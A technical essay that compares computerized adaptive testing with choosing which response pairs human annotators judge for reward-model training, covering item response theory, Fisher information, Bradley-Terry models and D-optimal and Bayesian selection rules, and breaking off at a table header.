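# Using adaptive testing methods to choose which comparisons human annotators judge

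## How adaptive testing works and how it resembles collecting human preferences

In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a program selects each question using the test taker's earlier answers. A correct answer usually brings a harder question and a wrong answer an easier one. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Nurses, pharmacists and emergency medical technicians in the United States now take adaptive licensing exams. Testing programmes use the method because an adaptive test is usually much shorter than a fixed one and measures at least as precisely.

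AI developers have a similar need to economize. They train language models partly on human judgements. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give each response a score that predicts human preference, and developers train the language model to write responses that score well. Annotators cost money, and a developer can produce far more pairs of responses than anyone could read, so developers have to choose which pairs to pay for. Testing programmes have been choosing questions under a similar limit for decades. How far their experience helps depends on how alike the two jobs are. The equations are very similar, but the circumstances are less so.

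### The testing loop

*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) describes three steps that repeat for every item, meaning a test question with known statistical properties.

The program first estimates the test taker's ability, starting from the expected value, often the average score, and updating after each answer. A common method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. This can fail early in a test, because if someone has answered everything correctly so far, the best-fitting ability is infinite. Some programs therefore begin with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior assumption about how ability varies in the population, and switch to maximum likelihood by the end.

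An adaptive test also needs a stopping rule. Many tests stop after a fixed number of items, which gives everyone the same workload. Others stop once the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a target. The NCLEX, the American nursing licence exam, only has to sort candidates into pass and fail, and its length varies from 85 to 150 items according to NCLEX (2026). NCSBN, the council that runs the exam, explains in its video *NCLEX Exam* (2013) that the most common rule is to stop when it is 95% certain that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.

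If the test continues, the program chooses another item. Content rules keep the proportions of, say, arithmetic, algebra and geometry the same for everybody. Among the items those rules allow, the program looks for one that will be informative about this person. An exposure rule may then hold that item back because too many people have already seen it, and future test takers could answer it from memory rather than skill. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the exam's plain-language guide, explains that candidates should find every item challenging because the computer aims each one at their level.

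### What makes an item informative

To estimate ability and to pick an informative item, the program needs a formula that links ability to answers. Testers get it from item response theory, the statistical framework behind nearly all the major adaptive tests. In its two-parameter logistic model, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which someone has an even chance of getting it right, and a is its discrimination. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. Testers commonly put ability on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A three-parameter version of the model adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

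Fisher information is a measure of how far an answer should narrow the uncertainty about ability. For the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

up to a scaling constant. (Han includes a factor of 1.702 squared, which changes the units and leaves the order of the items alone.) Information adds up across items, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total. Take someone of average ability, θ = 0, and four items with a = 1:

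| Difficulty b | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to equal one perfectly matched item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| −1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| −2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| −4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

A test of twenty items from the top row has a standard error of about 0.45. With twenty items from the bottom row, the error is about 1.7, which is larger than the spread of ability in the whole population, so the test would be nearly useless.

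A very easy item provides little information because its answer is almost certain in advance. If the answer is right 98% of the time, a right answer barely nudges the estimate, and a wrong answer, which would nudge it a lot, comes only 2% of the time. Fisher information is the average squared size of these nudges. With a = 1 and P as the probability of a right answer, the nudge is 1 − P after a right answer and P after a wrong one, so the average square is P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P², which simplifies to P(1 − P).

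The formula squares the discrimination parameter a, so doubling a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information in a perfectly matched item, from 0.25 to 1. But a higher a also concentrates the information in a narrower range of ability. If the item is two units too easy, it provides only 0.071 with a = 2, compared with 0.105 with a = 1. A highly discriminating item is therefore a good choice only when the program already has a rough estimate of the test taker's ability.

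Suppose we run this loop for two items. The program starts with a normal distribution for ability, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uses the most probable value as its estimate. It picks an item with a = 1 and b = 0. The test taker gets it right, and the estimate rises to 0.40. The next item has a = 1 and b = 0.40. The test taker gets it wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.07. After both items, the standard deviation has shrunk only from 1 to about 0.82. Reducing it to 0.3 would take around forty well-matched items with a = 1.

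### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers can train AI on many mathematics and coding problems without a reward model, by checking answers with a program and rewarding the correct ones. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks have no such rule for checking answers. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or for a good summary, so the reward has to come from data about what people prefer.

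Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistical recipe. It starts by supposing that every response has an unobserved score, r. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the chance of preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

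When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 4 has a 98% chance. These percentages match those in the table of test items because both follow the same curve.

Scores for individual responses would be of little use alone, since the language model will go on to write responses that no annotator has seen. The reward model therefore works from features. A language model can turn a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, and in the simplest reward model the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights β. Subtract B's numbers from A's and call the result x, the feature difference. Then

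P(A preferred to B) = σ(x·β)

and training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression: find the β that makes the annotators' choices most probable. Comparisons only ever reveal differences. Adding ten points to every response's score would change no prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single score, then training the whole network on the comparisons. The features therefore change during training along with the weights. Formulas for choosing comparisons often rely on a linear model with fixed features, which is an approximation.

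Under that approximation, the Fisher information from one comparison is

I = P(1 − P) x xᵀ

The factor P(1 − P) is the same as for the test item, but x xᵀ replaces a². This matrix has a row and a column for every feature because there are now many unknowns instead of one. Suppose one feature is length and another is politeness. Comparing two responses that differ only in length gives information about the weight on length but none about the weight on politeness. Comparing two nearly identical responses gives almost no information about any weight because x is close to zero, even though the predicted outcome is close to fifty-fifty. Among test items of equal discrimination, those with an even chance of success are the most informative. A program that applied this rule unchanged to comparisons could keep choosing near-duplicates.

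### Putting the parts side by side

In machine learning, letting a program choose which examples people should label is called active learning. Zhuang and colleagues match its parts to those of CAT, with the annotator corresponding to the examinee and the unlabelled data to the question bank. For reward modelling, the parts correspond as follows.

| Adaptive testing | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
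| Ability, θ | Reward parameters, β |
| Item, with difficulty b and discrimination a | Comparison, with feature difference x |
| Test taker | Annotator |
| Right or wrong answer | Choice of response A or B |
| Item bank | Pool of candidate comparisons |
| Test blueprint, which sets the share of each subject | Prompt mix, which sets the share of each kind of request |
| Stopping rule | Annotation budget |

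The analogy is weakest in the row that matches the test taker with the annotator. CAT measures many people, one at a time, on one or a few traits each, and it needs fewer questions because it chooses them to suit the person being tested. Annotators also answer questions, but the developer pools their answers to estimate a single β.

That β is also very large by the standards of testing. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. One item is enough to start measuring a single trait, but each comparison adds information only along the direction of its own x. With 4,096 weights, it takes at least 4,096 comparisons to cover every direction, unless the developer makes an outside assumption, for instance that most of the weights are small.

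Calibration also differs. Before an item counts towards anyone's score, a testing programme normally tries it out on a large group of people to estimate a and b, which then stay fixed during the test. A new comparison has no such history. The network partly makes up for this by computing x from the text, without asking anybody. But x doesn't capture how clear-cut people will find the choice, and the predicted probability P depends on β, which is still unknown. CAT has the same difficulty with θ over the first few items, but it can recover quickly because it has only one number to estimate.

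Comparisons are much easier to supply than test items, which are expensive to write and pretest and lose value as people see them. A language model can generate new responses on demand, and ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs. Liu and colleagues note that standard ranking models usually compare a fixed collection of things with stable scores, whereas reward modelling has to handle responses that a model keeps producing. Once developers train the language model to score well, it may start writing responses that were rare or absent among the pairs the annotators judged, and it may drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average over its own pool and still be wrong about the responses that training favours most.

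### When there is no answer key

Unlike an exam item, a comparison has no right answer, and this is the difference that worries measurement specialists most. If a strong candidate misses an easy item, the testers can suspect a slip or a faulty item, because they settled the correct answer beforehand. If an annotator picks the response that the model predicted would lose, the model may be wrong, the annotator may have been careless, or the annotator may have different preferences.

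Annotators sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In the annotation work for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with how AI assistants use what they remember, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The result is also consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats choices as partly random. An annotator who has a 0.8 probability of picking a particular response at each sitting would make the same choice both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

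The instability was concentrated in choices that participants had marked as only "slightly better", which were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models on the "much better" ones alone. This is awkward for adaptive testing because the factor P(1 − P) is largest for close calls. An annotator who wavers because the two responses are about equally good still provides evidence about β, while one who has no view and clicks anyway adds noise. The information formula gives the same value in both cases.

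Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled view, particularly on questions of value. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole process of training a language model on human judgements.) When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators might flip some verdicts, so the figure alone does not show that the removed answers reflected no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. This is a problem for adaptive selection, because it steers away from those clear cases and towards ones where annotators may have no stable preference.

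The basic Bradley-Terry model treats annotators as interchangeable, but they differ. A common refinement multiplies the score difference by a number for each annotator, which is higher for those whose choices follow the scores more closely. This number works like the discrimination parameter a, but it describes the annotator instead of the question. It cannot capture a disagreement over what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive, though both could judge consistently.

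### The closest existing practices

In adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ), judges grade student work by comparing pairs that a program chooses based on earlier judgements. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, call ACJ analogous to computerized adaptive testing (CAT) and list as an advantage that it needs no pretested item bank. Their 23 judges each made 150 comparisons among 564 essays, in total about 2% of the 158,766 possible pairs. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* explicitly uses the Bradley-Terry model for the same kind of task. The model gives each essay its own score and uses no features of the essays, so judgements about other essays can't help estimate the score of an essay that nobody has compared.

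Adaptive personality tests resemble preference collection more closely in another respect, because they measure several traits at once by asking people to choose between two statements. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2012) simulated such tests with as many as 25 dimensions in *Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items*. More than two million applicants to the US military have taken one such test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, according to Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2023) in *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation*. Its program assembles the pairs from pretested statements during the test, following a blueprint. A version from 2019 measures 17 traits with 170 scored pairs.

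## Preparing the pool and choosing the first comparisons

An adaptive test depends on work that a testing programme does before anyone takes the test. Developers who collect preferences need to do equivalent work, but they start with little information.

### Calibrating an item bank

Calibration means estimating the difficulty b and the discrimination a of every item. Glas's *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* divides it into two stages. In pretesting, the programme gives subsets of the items to subsets of people and fits an item response model to their answers. Once the computerized test is running, new answers can refine the estimates. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) use a small calibrated bank built for assessing cognitive impairment. Its developers collected answers from 730 people and ended up with 57 items. They are now expanding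 the bank to 500.

Difficulty is much easier to estimate than discrimination. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated the calibration of a bank modelled on a real English grammar test. With 500 people, the estimated difficulties correlated 0.99 with the true ones, but the estimated discriminations only 0.73. Doubling the sample raised the correlation for discrimination to 0.83. An item's difficulty can be estimated largely from the overall share of correct answers, but estimating its discrimination requires comparing that share between weaker and stronger people, so the sample has to include enough of both.

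Rough calibration does not necessarily ruin the scores. *The effects of item calibration sample size and item pool size on adaptive testing* reports a simulation with calibration samples of 500 to 2,000 people and pools of 100 to 300 items. Estimated ability correlated highly with true ability whenever the test was long enough.

Even 500 people is a lot for a small programme. Suppose 300 people a year take a 40-item exam. If they all get the same form, each item collects 300 answers. If the exam is adaptive and draws on a bank of 400 items, the average item collects only 30, and most of the answers go to the items selected most often. An adaptive exam also gives hard items mainly to strong candidates and easy items to weak ones, which makes it harder to estimate how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Small programmes therefore often begin with fixed forms, add a few unscored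 trial items to each, and switch to adaptive testing once they have enough answers.

Comparisons can't go through the same process because each one usually gets only one or a few judgements. In reward modelling, most of the preparation comes from the pretrained language model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) freezes the language model and estimates uncertainty only for the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 weights. The annotators' choices are then needed only to estimate those weights, β.

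Labels from a public dataset or a previous round of annotation can provide a starting value for β. But they come from other annotators and often concern an older model's responses. A developer would do better to treat them as a prior that new judgements can override than to fix β in advance, as a testing programme does with a and b.

### When the first estimates are poor

Suppose someone with an ability of −1.6 guesses the first item correctly. As in the earlier two-item example, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.40. The program then uses one of its best items, with a = 2 and b = 0.40, because it is the most informative at 0.40. That item is two units too hard for this person, so it provides less information than one of the same difficulty with a = 1.

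Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) has a cold-start problem because the program lacks usable score estimates when it first needs them to choose comparisons well. An ordinary adaptive test can recover from a poor start within a few items, but ACJ takes longer because every essay has its own unknown score. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) describes how this happens. The program has no scores at first, so it pairs essays at random. A weak essay may beat other weak essays and get a high score. The program then pairs it with strong essays, to which it predictably loses, but its score may take several more comparisons to come down.

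One of the remedies testers use is a Bayesian starting estimate, which keeps the first few answers from moving the estimate too far. A prior on the reward weights does the same for a reward model. In practice, this prior is a penalty on large weights.

Another remedy is to consider a range of values instead of a single estimate. In *Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing*, Veerkamp and Berger (1994) proposed criteria that do this, including an interval information criterion that, as Han explains it, averages each item's information over the confidence interval around the current estimate. In their simulations, this criterion did somewhat better than ordinary Fisher information for people of extreme ability.

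Averaging information over a range of abilities reduces the preference for highly discriminating items but doesn't remove it, so the program would still use those items first. For example, consider two items with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 1, when the ability estimate is 0. The first item is four times as informative at that estimate. Averaged over abilities from −2 to 2, it provides 0.48 against 0.19, or about two and a half times as much.

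The Kullback-Leibler criterion, which Chang and Ying introduced to adaptive testing, measures how well one answer would distinguish the current estimate θ₀ from some other ability θ:

K(θ, θ₀) = P(θ₀) log[P(θ₀)/P(θ)] + (1 − P(θ₀)) log[(1 − P(θ₀))/(1 − P(θ))]

The program averages K over a range around θ₀ and narrows the range as answers come in. When θ is very close to θ₀, K is approximately half the Fisher information times (θ − θ₀)², so the two criteria agree late in a test. They can disagree early, when the true ability may be far from the estimate, because Fisher information describes only abilities close to the estimate.

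Chang and Ying also proposed a-stratification, which saves the most discriminating items for later. Han's example has 90 eligible items and a test of nine. The program sorts the items by discrimination (a) into three groups of 30. It picks the first three items from the least discriminating group, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the most discriminating group, each time matching difficulty to the current estimate. Highly discriminating items are often harder, so a group sorted by discrimination alone may lack easy items. A later version first divides the items by difficulty and then sorts them by discrimination within each division. The method needs a large pool and a fixed test length, which determines when the later stages begin.

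Li and colleagues object more generally that the usual rules look only one item ahead. They trained a neural network on simulated tests to plan the whole sequence. It needed an average of 11.2 items to reach a set precision on their cognitive test, compared with 12.6 for the best of the usual rules.

Averaging transfers well to preference data. Cercola and colleagues place a bell curve around the best-fitting weights and set its width by how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. Their program can use the resulting uncertainty in each predicted preference when it selects a comparison. Saving the best items for later transfers less well, because a test item has to serve many people, whereas a developer usually needs each comparison only once and can generate more. Careful annotators are scarcer than comparisons, so a developer could give the first batch to ordinary annotators and keep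 the experts' time for the closer comparisons that come later.

### Capitalization on chance

If 100 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and their calibration errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ten highest estimates will average about 1.4. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so a program that picks those ten items will report about twice as much information as they provide. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. The effect is smaller in a real bank, where items' true discriminations differ, but any program that selects items by their estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high.

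Van der Linden and Glas studied the problem in adaptive tests in a 2000 paper. According to Olea and colleagues, they simulated tests using the parameters of 100 items from an English exam in Dutch schools and varied the number of people used for calibration. Items calibrated on smaller samples, especially of only 250 people, appeared more often at every level of ability. This held even for 40-item tests and under several rules for selecting items and estimating ability. Items with below-average discrimination hardly ever appeared.

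In some conditions, the average error in estimated ability was larger when the program chose 20 items from a bank of 1,200 than when it chose from a smaller bank. A larger bank gives the program more chances to pick an item that looks better than it is.

Olea and colleagues tested whether this would hold in a bank with more discriminating items. They compared adaptive tests with tests of randomly chosen items, using banks of 197 and 788 items. In the random tests, about half the items had overestimated discrimination, as expected. In the adaptive tests with the larger bank and a calibration sample of 500, the share passed 90% for some people of moderate ability. For abilities between −1 and 2, the program overestimated the test's information by roughly 12% to 24% with a sample of 1,000 and by about 30% with a sample of 500. The largest overestimate was close to 40%, which makes the reported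 standard error about 15% too small.

The actual errors in the ability estimates were no larger with the smaller sample over most of that range, so the main harm in this simulation was overconfidence. This matters most for a test that stops at a target standard error, because it will stop too soon.

There are ways to limit the damage:

- **Ignoring discrimination.** Olea and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by matching items on difficulty alone, but the ability estimates became less accurate.
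- **Starting almost at random.** The progressive method gives information more weight as the test goes on. It reduced the overstatement without making the estimates less accurate.
- **Separating selection from scoring.** Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, proposed checking adaptive results by cross-validation. In a related method that Olea and colleagues describe, the programme calibrates its bank twice and uses one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them.
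- **Using a simpler model.** Hsu, in a review of *Capitalization on Item Calibration Error in Adaptive Testing*, the paper from 2000, lists the one-parameter model as an option for small samples. It gives every item the same discrimination, so there are no differences in a to select on.

Testing programmes also write clones, which are variants of a parent item. *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing* describes a model in which the clones' parameters vary around the parent's values. A developer could treat comparisons from one prompt similarly, using judgements on some to help estimate how clear-cut the others will be.

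### Errors in an immature reward model

With a frozen language model, the program computes x from the text, so x has no sampling error of the kind that affects a. Chance also affects other estimates. For example, if a developer ranks 100 annotators by their consistency on 20 judgements each and sends most of the work to the top ten, those ten will probably be less consistent on later judgements than they were on the first 20.

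Uncertainty estimates can mislead in the same way. Cercola and colleagues recall that "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained several reward models and chose the comparisons on which they disagreed most. The paper reported that this made performance worse on some tasks. One possible reason is that disagreement between models trained on few labels is noisy, so the largest disagreements are partly due to chance.

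Mistakes are harder to fix when the reward model makes them with high confidence. Suppose that confident-sounding responses in the first batch were usually correct, so the reward model learns to favour a confident tone. Later, it gives a false response that sounds confident a 95% chance of beating a correct one that hedges. The factor P(1 − P) is then 0.0475, about a fifth of its maximum, so a program that looks for close calls will skip the pair, even though an annotator's answer would probably have exposed the mistake. Continuing to choose some comparisons at random gives such pairs a chance of selection that doesn't depend on the reward model.

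### Starting from text similarity

De Vrindt and colleagues tried to give ACJ a better start by using the essays themselves. Their program turns each essay into a list of numbers and first pairs essays whose numbers are similar, on the assumption that similar texts tend to be of similar quality. As judgements accumulate, it relies more on the estimated scores and favours pairs whose scores are close, which are the pairs with high Fisher information. The weight on the score-based part is

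w = (m/40)^0.4

where m is the number of comparisons the essay has already had, up to 40. The weight is 0 for the first comparison, 23% after one, 57% after ten and 100% after 40. The researchers chose the exponent 0.4 after preliminary simulations.

They tested the rule on 141 research proposals and 150 essays about wildlife conservation, all by 16-year-olds. They treated scores from an earlier round of random pairings as the true scores, simulated judges' decisions with the Bradley-Terry model, and ran each selection rule 100 times.

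The new rule improved accuracy only slightly. With the best text representation, reliability (the squared correlation between estimated and true scores) was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than with random pairing, close to what ordinary ACJ achieved. The new rule did more to improve the program's own estimate of reliability. With ordinary ACJ, that estimate was 25% too high for the proposals and 52% too high for the wildlife essays after ten comparisons per essay, and the gap between estimated and actual reliability took about 20 comparisons per essay to fall below 0.05. The new rule closed the gap sooner, though random pairing closed it sooner still for the wildlife essays.

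The results also depended on how the program represented the texts. Weighted word counts did no better than a random start for the research proposals. The students had chosen their own topics, so shared vocabulary may have reflected topic more than quality. Document embeddings, which a neural network learns for each text as a whole, did better than the random start in both sets.

Developers of reward models can use the same gradual schedule, but the similarity rule would give them less useful pairs. In ACJ, comparing two texts of similar quality is informative even when the texts are nearly identical, but a reward model learns almost nothing from near-duplicates. The first batch needs pairs that differ in a variety of ways.

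### From the pool to the first adaptive batch

The developer first chooses the prompts and responses for the pool. The prompts should cover the requests that the language model will receive. The responses should include some from the model that the developer is about to train, because the reward model will have to score more like them. The developer can remove near-duplicates.

The developer can choose a varied first batch before anyone has judged a comparison. A reward model whose weights all start at zero gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The information from each comparison is then ¼ x xᵀ, where x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, so it depends only on the text. One way to choose the batch is D-optimal selection, which maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix. This tends to favour unusual pairs, so part of the batch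 should be a plain random sample. The developer should keep some of that sample out of training to use as a test set.

The size of the batch depends on the number of weights. With d weights and n random comparisons, the typical standard error of a predicted score difference is about 2√(d/n), assuming fixed features, no prior and mostly close contests. For the 512 weights in Cercola and colleagues' final layer, this gives:

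| Random comparisons | Standard error | True chance for a pair predicted at 50%, within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 27% to 73% |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 38% to 62% |
| 32,768 | 0.25 | 44% to 56% |

The formula is optimistic when n is small. With only 512 comparisons, a model with 512 weights can usually fit every judgement perfectly. The maximum likelihood estimates of the weights then go to infinity, as the estimate of someone's ability does when they answer every question correctly. A good prior reduces the number of comparisons needed, while comparisons with an obvious winner increase it.

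The last choice is when to begin adapting. The developer can decide by checking the reward model's predictions against the held-out random comparisons. Among the pairs where the model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response about 70% of the time. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the next batch should still be mostly random. Once the predictions match annotators' choices, the developer can raise the share of adaptively chosen comparisons from batch to batch. With a total budget of 2,000 comparisons and no useful prior, the predictions may never become accurate enough to begin adapting.

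## Choosing the next comparison

Testing programmes have two simple rules for choosing the next item. Each has a close counterpart for comparisons, but the two counterparts can lead to almost opposite choices.

### Maximum information and difficulty matching

Under the maximum information rule, the program computes each eligible item's Fisher information at the current ability estimate and picks the item with the most. Under the simpler difficulty matching rule, it picks the item whose difficulty b is closest to the estimate. Han points out that the two rules choose essentially the same items under the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination.

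Difficulty matching and the maximum information rule can pick different items when discrimination varies. Suppose the ability estimate is 0 and two items are left, one with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, the other with b = 1 and a = 2. Difficulty matching picks the first, which the test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly and which provides 0.25 of information. The maximum information rule picks the second because it provides 2² × 0.105 = 0.42, even though the test taker has only a 12% chance of answering it correctly. Testing programmes rarely use maximum information alone because it overuses a few highly discriminating items.

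Uncertainty sampling applies the idea of difficulty matching to comparisons. A comparison has a predicted fifty-fifty outcome when the two responses have equal scores, just as a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly when an item's difficulty equals their ability. Difficulty matching ignores an item's discrimination, and uncertainty sampling similarly ignores the feature difference x. Ignoring x matters more, because x determines both how much information an answer can provide and which weights that information concerns.

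### Measuring information about many weights

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the maximum information idea to reward models. They start from the Fisher information in one comparison, which follows from the same averaging of nudges as for a test item. Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers response A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the observed choice is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to the weights β is (y − P)x. That slope is (1 − P)x with probability P and −Px with probability 1 − P. Multiplying each slope by its own transpose and averaging gives

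P(1 − P)² x xᵀ + (1 − P)P² x xᵀ = P(1 − P) x xᵀ

Information from separate comparisons adds up to a matrix, M. Its inverse, M⁻¹, approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, which has their variances on the diagonal.

With a single unknown, information is one number, so the program can rank items by it. With several unknowns, information is a matrix. Matrices have no such natural order, so the program has to reduce the matrix to a number before it can choose. Statisticians have studied ways of doing this for decades in optimal experimental design, and they name the criteria by letter.

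D-optimality maximizes the determinant of M. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, with a volume proportional to 1/√det(M), so maximizing the determinant shrinks the ellipsoid as fast as possible. This favours comparisons with large feature differences in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly, as long as the outcome is not too predictable.

A-optimality minimizes the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the weights' variances. It favours comparisons that provide information about the least certain weights, but its choices depend on the features' units. If a developer multiplies a feature by ten, the variance of its weight falls a hundredfold, and that weight will have almost no effect on A-optimal selection. Changing the units does not affect the D-optimal ranking.

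G-optimality favours comparisons that minimize the variance of predictions, usually the largest variance in a chosen set. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality partly for convenience, because unlike A-optimality it doesn't require inverting the information matrix, and unlike G-optimality it doesn't require deciding in advance which predictions matter.

When there are fewer comparisons than weights, the determinant is zero whatever the program chooses. The Bayesian version of D-optimality avoids this by adding the information in a prior to M. The effect of one more comparison is then easy to compute:

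det(M + P(1 − P) x xᵀ) = det(M) × (1 + P(1 − P)v), where v = xᵀM⁻¹x

Here v is the variance of the predicted score difference. D-optimal selection therefore favors comparisons with a high product of P(1 − P), which measures how close the predicted outcome is to even, and v, which measures how imprecise the model's estimate of the score difference is. Uncertainty sampling uses only P(1 − P).

### Four candidate comparisons

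Take a reward model with two features and current weights β = (0, 0.847). The judgements so far have provided information M = diag(4, 1), so the standard errors of the weights are 0.5 and 1. The program can choose among four comparisons:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference x | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 3) |
| Predicted chance of the likelier winner | 50% | 70% | 54% | 93% |
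| P(1 − P) | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.248 | 0.068 |
| Variance of the score difference, v | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Growth factor of the determinant | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.61 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks them A, C, B, D. D-optimal selection ranks them D, B, A, C, which reverses the order except that A still ranks above C.

The reversal happens because v varies far more than P(1 − P) does. P(1 − P) falls by a factor of less than four from the least predictable comparison to the most predictable, while v rises 180-fold from C to D. C is close to fifty-fifty mainly because its two responses are nearly the same, so the answer would reveal very little. A's outcome is uncertain even though its responses differ, but the comparison concerns the first weight, for which the model already has a fairly precise estimate.

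D's x points in the same direction as B's but is three times as long. This makes the outcome more predictable, which cuts P(1 − P) to about a third of its value for B. But x xᵀ grows with the square of the length, so it is nine times as large, and D is nearly three times as informative as B. As x gets longer in this direction, information peaks when the favourite has about a 92% chance of winning, then falls. A comparison with x = (0, 6) would have a 99.4% favourite and be about as informative as B.

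D's lead also depends on an estimate that may be wrong. If the true second weight is 2, just over one standard error above the estimate, D's favourite wins 99.8% of the time. D then multiplies the determinant by only 1.02, compared with 1.10 for B. Highly discriminating test items cause the same problem early in a test. Deep networks make it worse because their features change with training. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models.

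Developers collect judgements in batches, which makes choosing comparisons harder. Suppose the pool holds many copies of D. If the program picks the top-scoring comparisons without updating M, it will fill the batch with copies of D. If it updates M after each pick, it will still pick 15 copies before A becomes the better choice. Finding the exact best batch would require checking every possible combination. As a shortcut, Shen and colleagues compute M from the whole pool and score each comparison by how quickly the determinant would fall if that comparison counted for less. This is fast, and near-duplicates lower one another's scores because the pool contains them all, but the program can still pick several of them.

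The best comparison also depends on who will judge it. Liu and colleagues describe programs that choose the comparison and the annotator together, using a consistency multiplier for each annotator. Like discrimination in a test item, the multiplier is squared in the formula for information, but a higher multiplier also makes answers more predictable, which reduces information. Giving B to an annotator with a multiplier of 2 instead of 1 raises its information about the second weight from 0.21 to 0.52. The same change lowers D's information from 0.61 to 0.22, because the answer would be almost certain. Under this model, the most consistent annotators add the most information on closer comparisons.

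### Averaging over plausible reward models

D-optimal selection computes P as if the current weights were correct. A Bayesian method can instead average over all the weights that remain plausible. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) picks the comparison whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the weights, measured as entropy in bits. This expected reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the weights.

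Computing the uncertainty about thousands of weights before and after every possible answer would be slow. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, point to a useful symmetry: the answer reveals as much about the weights as the weights would reveal about the answer. The program can therefore work from predictions alone:

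mutual information = H(average P) − average H(P), where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. For one comparison, the first set gives response A a 95% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy under either set alone is only 0.29 bits. The answer is therefore expected to provide 0.71 bits of information about which set is right. For another comparison, both sets predict 50%, so the answer provides no information about which is right. Uncertainty sampling rates the two comparisons equally because the average prediction is 50% for both.

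BALD thus favours comparisons for which plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions. It is closely related to D-optimality. If the uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution, its entropy depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix, and the expected gain is roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the comparison shrinks this determinant. For the four candidates, BALD gives about 0.04 bits for A, 0.12 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.38 for D.

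Maximum reward difference, the opposite of uncertainty sampling, chooses the comparison with the largest predicted score gap, often between an apparently excellent response and an apparently terrible one. The annotator's judgment usually adds little information if the model is right, but it can reveal that a confident prediction was wrong.

The rules order the four candidates as follows, with G-optimality applied to the predictions for these same four comparisons:

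| Rule | The program picks the comparison that | Order |
|---|---|---|
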